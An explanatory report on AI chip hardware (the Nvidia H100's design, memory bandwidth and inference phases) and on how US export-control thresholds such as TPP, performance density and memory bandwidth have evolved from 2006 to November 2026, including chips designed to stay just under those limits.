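# Which Hardware Properties of AI Chips Can Export Controls Verify?

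## What is inside an AI chip, and what does an export rule need to know about it?

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before they send certain processors to certain countries or buyers. The United States has had the most far-reaching controls since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces them, first restricted the fastest chips for China. BIS has rewritten the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. No instrument can measure a chip's usefulness for AI at a port or factory gate, so the rules rely on hardware properties, such as how many calculations a chip performs per second. How well those properties indicate what a chip can do depends on what is inside it.

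An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw computer games. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue. The example here is the SXM5 version of Nvidia's H100, which is made for data-centre servers. The H100 is no longer the newest chip, but outside researchers have studied its design closely.

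### From the arithmetic units outward

The H100 is built around a single piece of silicon, the die, which measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors. According to NVIDIA (2022), 132 small processors called streaming multiprocessors (SMs) work in parallel on it, and each contains four tensor cores. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of two matrices and adds up the products. This operation, the multiply-accumulate, makes up most of the computation in AI models. Nvidia's preliminary launch figures put the chip's peak at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less exact, and halving their length usually doubles the speed.

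Arithmetic units need data to work on, and data arrives slowly. Fast memory (SRAM) takes up a lot of silicon per byte, while dense memory (DRAM) costs less per byte but is slower and sits outside the die. Designers therefore arrange memories in a hierarchy, from small and fast next to the arithmetic units to large and slow further away. Keeping data close also saves energy. Patel and Singh, using figures for an older manufacturing process, estimate that one 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the die.

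The table uses NVIDIA's figures for the H100's capacities and link speeds. The main memory bandwidth, 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), because NVIDIA's launch post gave only a provisional 3 TB/s. The post does not list cache speeds, so the table takes them from *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested an H800, a close relative of the H100 with the same 50 MB L2 cache, fewer active SMs and slower main memory. It reported bytes per clock cycle, which the table converts to bytes per second at the H800's top clock rate.

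| Level | Place | Capacity | Speed | Delay (clock cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | In each SM | 256 KB per SM, 33 MB in all | Over 100 TB/s (older A100 chip) | 1 (A100) |
| L1 cache and shared memory | In each SM | 256 KB per SM, 33 MB in all | About 25 TB/s (H800) | 33 (H800) |
| L2 cache | On the die, common to all SMs | 50 MB | About 8 TB/s (H800) | 265 to 502 (H800) |
| Co-packaged memory (HBM3) | Five stacks beside the die | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 656 (H800, with older HBM2e) |
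| NVLink | To other GPUs | n/a | 0.9 TB/s, both directions together | n/a |
| PCIe | To the host computer | n/a | 0.128 TB/s, both directions together | n/a |

Registers hold the numbers that an SM is currently working on. The L1 cache holds the block of a matrix that the SM will need next, and programmers can directly manage part of this memory as "shared memory". The L2 cache serves every SM and keeps data that several of them reuse, which reduces accesses to off-die memory. Together, these total about 116 MB of on-chip memory.

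Luo and colleagues found that L2 delays are about 6.5 times those of L1, and main-memory delays only about twice those of L2. The H100's HBM, which sits outside the die, is 1,600 times as large as its L2, which is only 1.5 times as large as all its L1 caches combined. These figures only partly fit the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that each level of memory is about ten times slower and 100 to 1,000 times larger than the one above it.

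High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM mounted in the same package as the processor and joined to it by very wide connections. CSIS's analysis of the December 2024 rules, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, cites an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Gaming GPUs use cheaper GDDR memory. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Luo and colleagues also tested, has 24 GB of it at about 1 TB/s. Its 72 MB L2 cache is larger than the H100's, so cache size alone does not distinguish data-centre chips from gaming chips.

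Cerebras and Groq tried leaving out HBM and keeping everything on the die, but language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and both companies had to add external DRAM, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The weights of GPT-3, the numbers that the model learned in training, take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. Five H100s can hold them in HBM, but holding them in on-chip memory alone would take about 3,000 H100s, even if every byte were free.

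Large models therefore run across many chips, and the links between those chips are part of the computing system. NVLink connects GPUs directly, and NVIDIA's design extends it to up to 256 GPUs. PCIe, which is slower, connects the GPUs to the host computer.

### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets a model's weights. Inference, which means running the finished model, has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The two phases put very different loads on the hardware, and the roofline model can quantify the difference. Under the roofline model, a chip's attainable speed is the smaller of P and B × I, where P is its peak computing speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations a task performs for each byte it fetches from main memory. For the H100, P divided by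 B is about 300, so a task that performs fewer than about 300 operations per byte leaves arithmetic units idle.

Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which fill 16 GB at 16 bits each. To write one token for one user, the chip must fetch all 16 GB and perform about 16 billion operations, one per byte. Fetching takes nearly 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 16 microseconds, so the tensor cores sit idle more than 99% of the time and the chip can write at most about 210 tokens per second. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the output, while doubling the computing speed would barely change it.

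During prefill, by contrast, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 4,000 times for a 4,000-token prompt. This is far above the threshold of 300, so computing speed limits how fast prefill runs.

Operators narrow the gap in decode by batching, which means answering many users in step so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. One part of the load does not shrink. As it reads and writes, the model stores a record of every earlier token, the key-value cache, so that it need not recompute them. Patel and Singh give its size in bytes as

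2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads in each layer, d the length of each head's vector and n the number of tokens. The first 2 stands for keys and values, and the last for two bytes per number. For Llama 3 8B this comes to about 131 KB per token, or 537 MB for a 4,000-token conversation. At 128,000 tokens, more than the original model accepts, it would reach 17.2 GB and outweigh the model itself. Each user has a separate cache and the chip reads it again at every step, so this part of decode stays short of memory bandwidth at any batch size.

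Training resembles prefill: the chip processes whole sequences in parallel, and computing speed usually sets the limit. But training also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. This takes far more memory than inference, and the chips must combine their results across the whole cluster. NVIDIA gives the example of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model trained on 2,048 A100 GPUs for eight weeks. Such runs need high interconnect bandwidth. When decode runs on several chips, they send small messages very often, and Ma and Patterson argue that the delay of each message then matters more than bandwidth.

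Data centres often run prefill and decode on separate servers, which makes it practical to build or buy a different chip for each, so a country short of one kind may still have enough of the other.

### How the control works

The US Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled item a code, its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips and HBM fall under ECCN 3A090. According to the wording reproduced in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), one way for a chip to fall under this entry is to have a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is computing speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, based on Nvidia's launch figures.

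A chip above the line needs a licence for some destinations and some buyers. A "ban" is this licence requirement plus what CSIS describes as a stated policy of presuming that applications will be denied. Until November 2026 the requirement covered about 40 countries, as well as companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever they took delivery, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The rule in force since November 19 adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also covers data centres anywhere that rent more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to some 750 H100s, to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. A chip's rated speed therefore affects whether a data centre is covered, as well as whether a shipment needs a licence.

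An exporter can ask BIS for a formal ruling, but it usually decides which entry fits its product and keeps the records itself. According to CSIS, BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, and relies on companies' internal compliance for much of its effect. The firm that wants to sell a chip therefore initially supplies the number that determines whether the chip needs a licence.

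*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale and detect when it passes through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Basing the controls on a better-chosen hardware property would fix misclassification, but chips could still be diverted even if all of them were classified honestly and accurately.

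### Four tests for a threshold property

A property can carry an export rule if it passes four tests: relevance, permanence, independent measurement and durability.

A property is relevant if it tracks the capability that worries the government. Computing speed does this well for prefill and much less well for decode, as the Llama arithmetic shows. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) searched for the best chip designs that the rules still allowed. Its designs improved on a restricted chip by 4% in prefill and 27% in decode, as one would expect if the rules constrain arithmetic most. Nobody has built these designs. The paper also found that adding architectural limits to the limit on computing speed narrowed the spread in predicted performance by up to 42.4 times, which strongly suggests that a single number is too coarse.

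A property is permanent if it is hard to change after sale. Die area clearly meets this test. Computing speed is less permanent because it is the product of the number of arithmetic units and their clock rate, and the clock rate can vary. The RTX 4090 that Luo and colleagues tested ran at 2,710 MHz, above the 2,520 MHz that Nvidia advertises, and exceeded its official peak speed by about 8%.

Sellers classify their own chips, so someone else, whether a laboratory, a customs service or a packaging firm, must be able to check the figures. Capacities look like good candidates for such checks. In a pointer-chase test, a program reads a chain of memory addresses, each holding the location of the next. The tester lengthens the chain until the delay jumps, which happens when the data no longer fits in a cache. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports jumps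 that agree with the published cache sizes of two Nvidia chips. Speed is harder to measure. On the H800, Luo and colleagues reached only 63% of peak on average with an older family of matrix instructions, because the chip needs newer ones to run at full rate. A benchmark can therefore prove a chip's minimum speed, but a low result may only reflect poor software.

Nvidia's public documents are less complete for its recent designs than for older ones, so outsiders also have less to check against. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected specifications for 102 GPUs and had to infer some values because of these gaps.

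The last criterion is durability, or whether the property will mean the same thing in a few years. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that computing speed on 16-bit numbers has doubled every 1.43 years across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while the size and bandwidth of off-chip memory have taken more than three years to double. A fixed threshold on computing speed therefore becomes outdated faster than one on memory, and the ratio between the two also changes. Designers also change the boundaries that a rule depends on. Nvidia's Blackwell generation puts two dies in a package where the H100 has one, and Ma and Patterson describe proposals to build processing circuits into the base of the HBM stack, which would make it harder to distinguish processor from memory. BIS has already had to revise its tests once, in October 2023, when it dropped interconnect speed and adopted performance density,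 which is TPP divided by die area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

### Built-in and enabled capability

The difference between a chip's full die and the product sold complicates all four tests. An H100 doesn't use everything on its die. NVIDIA lists 144 SMs, 60 MB of L2 cache and connections for six HBM stacks on the full die, called GH100, while the H100 has 132 SMs, 50 MB of L2 cache and five HBM stacks.

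| | Full GH100 die | H100 SXM5 | H100 PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 144 | 132 | 114 |
| L2 cache | 60 MB | 50 MB | 50 MB |
| HBM stacks | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second, preliminary) | n/a | 1,000 | 800 |

A chip's built-in capability is what its silicon physically contains, and its enabled capability is what it is set to use when sold. Manufacturers leave parts switched off for ordinary reasons. A die this large often has a manufacturing flaw, and a maker that can disable the faulty SM can still sell the rest. Disabling more SMs also yields a cheaper product from the same design, such as the PCIe version of the H100, which has a fifth less computing speed on a die of the same size. On Nvidia's later B200, chips that look identical to software can have different physical SMs switched on, according to SemiAnalysis' *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*.

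An inspector needs different evidence to check built-in capability and enabled capability. A photograph of the die shows all 144 SMs but not how many are enabled, while a benchmark measures only the 132 that are. A rule based on enabled capability matches what the buyer receives, as long as the disabled parts stay disabled. A rule based on built-in capability doesn't depend on that, but it would treat the two H100 products as the same chip and count circuits that may never have worked.

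## Which chip properties do US export rules test?

BIS judges a chip mainly by its enabled capability and relies on the manufacturer's figures. The properties it examines have changed almost every year since 2022. This table lists the main thresholds, starting with the older rules for supercomputers.

| In force from | Property tested | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2006 | Composite Theoretical Performance of a computer | 260 million operations per second until 1998, then 2,000 million and higher |
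| April 24, 2006 | Adjusted Peak Performance of a computer | 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second |
| October 21, 2022 | Computing speed times bit length, together with interconnect bandwidth | 4,800 and 600 GB/s |
| November 17, 2023 | TPP, alone or with performance density | TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; lower tier from 2,400 with 1.6, or 1,600 with 3.2 |
| December 2, 2024 | Memory bandwidth density of HBM | More than 2 GB/s per square millimetre |
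| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or their sum | 1,400, 1,100 or 1,700 GB/s |
| January 15, 2026 | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s, to qualify for case-by-case review |
| November 19, 2026 | Aggregate TPP that a data centre provides to certain companies | More than 12 million |

### The supercomputer rules

The United States controlled exports of fast computers long before AI chips existed, and for more than a decade it ranked them by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a formula that combined many kinds of operation into one score. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), BIS said it abandoned CTP because the formula was hard to calculate and ranked computers badly. CTP credited operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then perform quickly for video and sound, so it overstated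 those processors' value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also treated collections of ordinary processors as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which BIS considered more important for national security.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states at the time that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. APP counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies peak speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, because non-vector machines reached a smaller share of their peak on real programs. A vector computer therefore crossed the threshold of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector computer at 2.5 trillion.

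Since 1999, officials had also received suggestions to count processors or to include memory and interconnect bandwidth in the formula. BIS rejected them all because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. Both kinds of bandwidth have since appeared in the rules for AI chips.

Export rules still use APP for computers, but it is a poor measure of AI chips because it ignores numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which AI models mostly use.

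### October 2022: computing speed with interconnect bandwidth

The 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, controlled advanced AI chips as a class. BIS had concluded that the chips' processing power could help China's military, including in weapons design, as it later noted in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

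The new entry, 3A090, covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, had to be at least 4,800. Its connections to chips other than memory had to carry at least 600 GB/s in both directions combined. Multiplying by bit length solved the problem that short numbers had caused under CTP, because a chip's higher speed on shorter numbers is roughly canceled out by their shorter length.

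The interconnect condition matched the concern about large training clusters. It also excluded gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which exceeds the 4,800 speed threshold but has no NVLink. Chips that did not meet the main test could still fall under 3A991.p, a much less restrictive entry that started at 8 trillion operations per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

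Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, so it narrowly met both conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, which had the A100's computing speed but only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the H100 modified in the same way.

| Chip | Speed times bit length | NVLink | PCIe | Total interconnect | Controlled in October 2022? |
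|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 664 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 464 GB/s | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 528 GB/s | No |

The H800's computing speed was more than three times the rule's threshold, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. The cut made it harder to combine many chips, but it did not prevent large training runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

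### October 2023: TPP with performance density

BIS received 43 sets of comments on its 2022 advanced-chip rules, some complaining that the rules were too complex to follow, according to its October 2023 rule. It rewrote 3A090 after long consultation with its industry advisory committees. The rewrite dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control at once. Mondaq quotes BIS as aiming to keep the controls effective, close loopholes and make the controls durable.

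The computing-speed threshold stayed at 4,800 under its new name, TPP. The main addition was performance density. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reproduces the thresholds in full. A chip belongs in the upper tier, 3A090.a, if either of these holds:

- its TPP is 4,800 or more;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more.

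A chip belongs in the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it misses the upper tier and either of these holds:

- its TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and its density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92;
- its TPP is 1,600 or more, and its density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

Mondaq calls the lower tier a "gray zone", where exporters have to notify BIS before selling.

TPP is calculated from the chip's theoretical peak speed:

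TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. TPP excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

Take the H100. Nvidia's final specification lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore

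2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

This is slightly less than the 16,000 that Nvidia's launch figures imply. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of all the logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 has one such die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is

15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

The H100 passes both tests for 3A090.a, each by a factor of more than three.

Performance density matters more for smaller chips. Suppose a company cut the H100 design into quarters and sold them as separate chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, and a buyer could use four of them to replace one H100. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so it would fall into the upper tier. A tenth of an H100 would fall outside that tier because its TPP of 1,583 is just under the minimum of 1,600.

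### Which other chips the 2023 thresholds caught

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its die area. TPP counts only the enabled computing units, but the die area includes the disabled ones too, so disabling part of a chip lowers its density as well as its TPP.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did this. It uses a die of the same size as the H100's but runs at only 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

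TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP was 32 points, or just over 1%, below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its density was below 3.2, the threshold for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. It therefore needed no licence under 3A090. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but Nvidia kept the interconnect at the H100's full 900 GB/s and raised the memory bandwidth from the H100's 3.35 TB/s to 4 TB/s. The rules no longer tested either property.

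The thresholds also covered products not usually described as AI accelerators. Each core in Intel's recent Xeon server processors has a matrix unit that can perform up to 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and a base clock of 2 GHz, so it can perform about 524 trillion of these operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 4,190. A data-centre chip with this TPP falls into at least the lower tier unless its logic dies cover more than about 2,600 square millimetres, over three times the H100's area. If the exporter calculated TPP at a clock speed 15% higher, the result would exceed 4,800 and the chip would fall into the upper tier.

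BIS's list of the kinds of processor covered by 3A090 does not mention general-purpose CPUs, but it only gives examples, so CPUs are not necessarily excluded. BIS faced a similar difficulty before 2006, when operations on short numbers inflated the scores of ordinary processors. It could remove those operations from the supercomputer formula, but an AI rule has to count them.

The rules treat gaming cards separately. A chip that is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. Above that, the seller may be able to use a licence exception that requires notice to BIS. 3A090 covers the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,285, and Nvidia made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,707. The exemption depends partly on the seller's intent, which no measurement of the chip can establish.

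### December 2024: the bandwidth density of memory stacks

Until the end of 2024, the AI-chip controls concentrated on processors. A Chinese company that could make its own processor dies, or have them made, could still buy foreign HBM to go with them. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes the December 2024 rule as extending the controls to memory. BIS justified the change by saying that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth.

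The new paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The density is the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack, or of its package if it has one. The H100's five stacks deliver 3,350 GB/s, or 670 GB/s each. A stack of that type covers about 121 square millimetres, so its density is about 5.5. At that speed, it would have to cover 335 square millimetres to bring its density down to 2.

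Dividing bandwidth by area makes the threshold harder to avoid than a limit on each stack's bandwidth, because a seller cannot get around it by offering smaller stacks. Exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024. Some HBM sales qualify for a licence exception.

3A090.c covers HBM sold by itself. It excludes HBM packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, and BIS then classifies the processor by its TPP and density. The H20 could therefore still be exported with 96 GB of HBM attached, even though the same stacks would have needed a licence if sold separately.

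### April 2025: the H20's memory and interconnect

On April 9, 2025 the US government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would need a licence. Nvidia reported in an April 15 filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD reported a similar requirement for its MI308.

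Nvidia's filing did not include figures for these bandwidths. According to press reports at the time, Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a licence if it had memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or a total of 1,700 GB/s or more. The H20's interconnect bandwidth, including PCIe, was about 1,028 GB/s, just below the interconnect threshold. Its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s was almost three times the memory threshold, which brought the chip under control.

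This was the first time the AI-chip controls tested the memory bandwidth of a finished processor. BIS imposed the test through letters to individual companies and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged, so someone reading only the Commerce Control List would have concluded that the H20 was free to export. Companies that had not received a letter could not be sure what the limit was.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured the company that it would grant the required licences. On December 8 President Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of the much faster H200 to China, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

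### January 2026: TPP and total DRAM bandwidth

BIS put the H200 decision into effect with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule keeps the licence requirement but replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, provided that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Chips that reach either limit still face a presumption of denial.

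BIS named two chips that qualify, and the ceilings fit them closely.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |

AMD's chip is only 81 points below the TPP ceiling. This suggests that BIS set the limits to fit products it had already chosen, rather than working out how much computing speed or memory bandwidth would be dangerous. The US government also used the same two properties to decide which chips face an import tariff that began on January 15, 2026. According to Customs and Border Protection, one tariff category covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also meet a DRAM bandwidth test. The H200's TPP falls in that range.

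Memory bandwidth was hard to define in 2006, and the definitions in the 2026 rule show why. Total DRAM bandwidth covers traffic between the chip and all its DRAM, whether stacked beside the processor or mounted separately, as GDDR is on a gaming card. Interconnect bandwidth covers the chip's other inputs and outputs but excludes links to chips in the same package. Traffic to DRAM that a chip reaches over a network could fit either definition. BIS requires exporters to count that traffic as DRAM bandwidth unless they have already counted it as interconnect bandwidth, so that none of it goes uncounted.

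An applicant must also report interconnect bandwidth, co-packaged memory capacity and peak power consumption, none of which has a ceiling, and explain any changes to the chip's specifications since launch. An independent US laboratory must confirm the main performance figures before export. For each product, the aggregate TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.

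In an MIT-led study of Nvidia's GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated the effect of such a policy change. They assumed that the controls would work perfectly and compared the performance of Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU with that of the best one China could buy. The gap was 23.6 times under the earlier rules and would shrink to 3.54 times under the proposed changes. These figures match the ratios of the chips' TPP. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 56,000, which is 23.6 times that of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200.

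The estimate depends on which property is compared. The B300 has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, twice the H20's and 1.7 times the H200's, so by this measure allowing the H200 narrowed the gap only slightly. The estimate also compares single chips, so it does not predict China's total computing power, which depends on how many licences BIS grants, on smuggling and on what Chinese companies can make themselves. The gap will widen again as Nvidia releases faster chips, unless BIS raises the ceiling.

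### November 2026: adding up TPP

All these rules apply when a chip crosses a border. A company that could not buy an H100 in China could still rent one in Malaysia. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia became some of the largest importers of US AI chips as controls on China tightened. BIS presented its November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

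A seller needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, Russia or Iran. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips involved. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings.

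BIS had tried adding up TPP before. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally withdrew most of it.

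The new limit has a wide scope:

- It covers all chips in 3A090 and related products, but not HBM sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- It can apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting them to the companies concerned, it needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence.
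- It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the operator reports it, according to Holland & Knight.
- It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country.

Besides the licence requirement for the five countries mentioned earlier, the rule has one for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. BIS also maintains that a 2023 control already requires a licence when a company from an arms-embargoed country uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

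TPP alone determines how many chips reach the limit. The next table takes each chip's TPP and the number of chips from National Law Review, then multiplies the number of chips by the manufacturer's listed memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Memory bandwidth per chip | Memory bandwidth of all those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 3.35 TB/s | 2,539 TB/s |
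| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 4.8 TB/s | 3,638 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 6 TB/s | 3,444 TB/s |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 8 TB/s | 2,672 TB/s |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 8 TB/s | 1,784 TB/s |

National Law Review gives the B300 a TPP of 54,000, while the MIT estimate fits a TPP of 56,000, so even calculations from published specifications can differ by a few per cent. Memory bandwidth differs more between chips: at the same total TPP, a data centre of H200s has twice as much as one of B300s. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a chip can generate answers, so the same legal limit allows considerably more of that work on the older H200s.

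### No limit on on-chip memory

None of the thresholds since October 2022 limits the amount of on-chip memory. Paragraphs a and b of 3A090 test only TPP and performance density, and paragraph c concerns HBM. The January 2026 ceilings cover TPP and DRAM bandwidth, and the longer list of specifications that applicants must report omits on-chip memory. The November 2026 rule changed who needs a licence and how chip factories must check their customers' designs, but the law firms' accounts of it describe no new test of the chip's memory. Factories may have to estimate a chip's total transistor count, which includes the transistors in its on-chip memory, but those transistors have no separate limit.

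On-chip memory can even help a chip avoid export controls. Adding more of it enlarges the die, which lowers the performance density without changing the TPP. It also reduces DRAM accesses, so two chips with the same total DRAM bandwidth can run a model at different speeds. The effect would be greatest in a chip that stored an entire small model on its die. Such a chip would need little DRAM bandwidth, so only its TPP and performance density could subject it to controls.

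## Which properties can be changed after a chip is made?

A limit on on-chip memory, or on any property the rules already test, would be of little use if buyers could change that property after the sale. How hard a property is to change depends mostly on whether the maker fixes it on the die, in the package, on the circuit board, or in settings such as fuses, firmware and drivers.

A manufacturer can alter almost anything between one product and the next, and Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit the export rules. A buyer has to work with the finished chip, so whether a property is permanent depends mainly on what buyers can change. The cost of changing each additional chip also matters. Once someone finds a way around a software limit, others can copy it for free, but a hardware change costs money on every chip.

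### Drivers and firmware

A driver is the program through which a computer's operating system controls the GPU. In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming GPUs, so Nvidia designed the drivers for its new RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, according to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The circuits on the die could still run at full speed. Nvidia had said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop users from removing the limit, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*.

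The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. Less than three weeks later, Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that Nvidia had accidentally released a driver without the complete code for limiting mining. Cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's cryptographic signature, which proves who issued a program but not that the program is the right one. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and these did not expire. The failure was partial because some other checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

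Nvidia extended the mining limit to more cards in May 2021. One mining program then restored about 70% of full speed, and another eventually restored all of it, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had apparently dropped the limit from its drivers in October 2022 without mentioning it in the release notes. One owner's RTX 3080 Ti then mined at twice its usual speed. Ethereum had stopped using mining a month earlier, so Nvidia had little reason left to keep the limit. Shilov, in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, thinks the limit still made the cards somewhat less attractive to miners. That may have been enough for Nvidia, but an export rule has to hold against buyers with much more at stake.

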